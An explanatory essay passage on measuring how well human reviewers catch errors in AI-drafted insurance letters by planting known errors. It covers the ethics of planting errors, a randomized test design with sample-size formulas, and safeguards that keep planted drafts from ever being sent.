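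Reviewers may also resent being tricked. In 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed patches to the volunteers who maintain Linux, without asking them first, to see whether reviewers would notice. The following year, after the same group sent more suspicious patches, a senior maintainer banned the university from contributing. The airport screeners who found their work more engaging, by contrast, had known that some of the guns were fake. Telling reviewers that some drafts contain planted errors, without saying which ones, weakens the test very little. The insurer would also do better to use the results to judge its prompts and workloads than to rank its staff, at least until it knows that the planted errors are fair.

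The most serious risk is that someone will act on a planted error as if it were real. Airports avoid this by showing the planted gun only on the screen. Anthropic did much the same by changing only the text that testers saw. The insurer could plant drafts about invented customers and have its software refuse to send them, whatever the reviewer clicks. It would need to test that block before planting the first draft. A hospital should never put a false dose in a real patient's record, where a nurse might act on it before anyone explained, but it could use an invented patient. People who catch a planted error also need to hear immediately that it was planted, before they telephone a customer or call the security team.

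### How to test a prompt

With planted errors, the insurer could find out whether its own prompt works. It would assign reviewers at random to work with or without the prompt, and plant errors in both groups' drafts in the first week and again in the eighth. The plants should appear at random points in the day. Chance should also decide which plants come early and which late, so that the late ones aren't harder. The insurer would count sound drafts that each group rejected, too. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

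| Detection rate | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| With the prompt | 30% | 18% |
| Without the prompt | 17% | 15% |

In this example, the prompt raised detection by 13 points at first and by three at the end. Without the second group, the insurer would have blamed the prompt for the whole 12-point fall, although detection also fell two points in the group that had no prompt. To test whether habituation caused the other 10 points, the insurer could give half of the first group a redesigned prompt in week nine and see whether their detection recovered.

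The number of plants depends on the size of the difference that the insurer wants to detect. For two detection rates a and b with an average of m, each group needs about this many:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a "significant" difference when there is no real one. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (80% power). For the 17% and 5% that Anthropic reported early and late in its sessions, m is 0.11 and the formula gives 1.52 ÷ 0.0144, or about 106 planted errors in each group, though detecting smaller differences would take many more.

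| Detection rates to tell apart | Planted errors per group |
|---|---|
| 17% and 5% | 106 |
| 15% and 25% | 250 |
| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 15% and 20% | about 900 |

Relying on natural errors would take far more work. If one draft in 50 is wrong, the insurer would need about 5,300 drafts per group to get 106 errors, and an expert would have to check every draft to find them. At three minutes per draft, that would take 265 hours per group.

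The formula assumes that every planted error is an independent test, which is true if 106 reviewers see one each. If ten reviewers split them, one careless person can account for a large share of the misses. The usual correction multiplies the number of plants by 1 + (plants per reviewer − 1) × r, where r measures how alike one reviewer's results are. If r is 0.1 and each reviewer sees 11 plants, the number doubles to 212, which takes about 20 reviewers per group. Giving the original ten more plants wouldn't be enough, because with that r, ten people can never provide as much information as 106 independent plants.

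If 20 reviewers each saw one planted error a day, they would review enough for the comparison in 11 working days, and the share of wrong drafts would rise only from 2% to 2.5%. But by then each reviewer would have seen the prompt 2,200 times. Attention to a repeated dialog can drop within the first few showings, so at 200 drafts a day the early period is over by mid-morning on the first day. To measure that period, the insurer would need about 106 reviewers per group, each with one planted error among their first 20 drafts. A smaller company could skip the early measurement and compare the two groups in later weeks, which is enough to show whether the prompt is still worth the time it takes.

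Feedback on missed planted errors complicates the test. Becker and colleagues recommend giving it immediately, since people who got feedback found more targets overall. But repeated feedback may also make reviewers read more carefully, and the insurer would then be measuring the effect of the planted errors as well as the prompt. It could withhold feedback until the test ends, then introduce it as a separate change and test that in the same way.

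Planted errors can also show whether a rejection has any effect. Jarmak points out that a review step can record a rejection without blocking the rejected action. If the insurer's reviewer rejects a planted letter and the software still queues it for posting, no prompt will help until someone fixes the queue.
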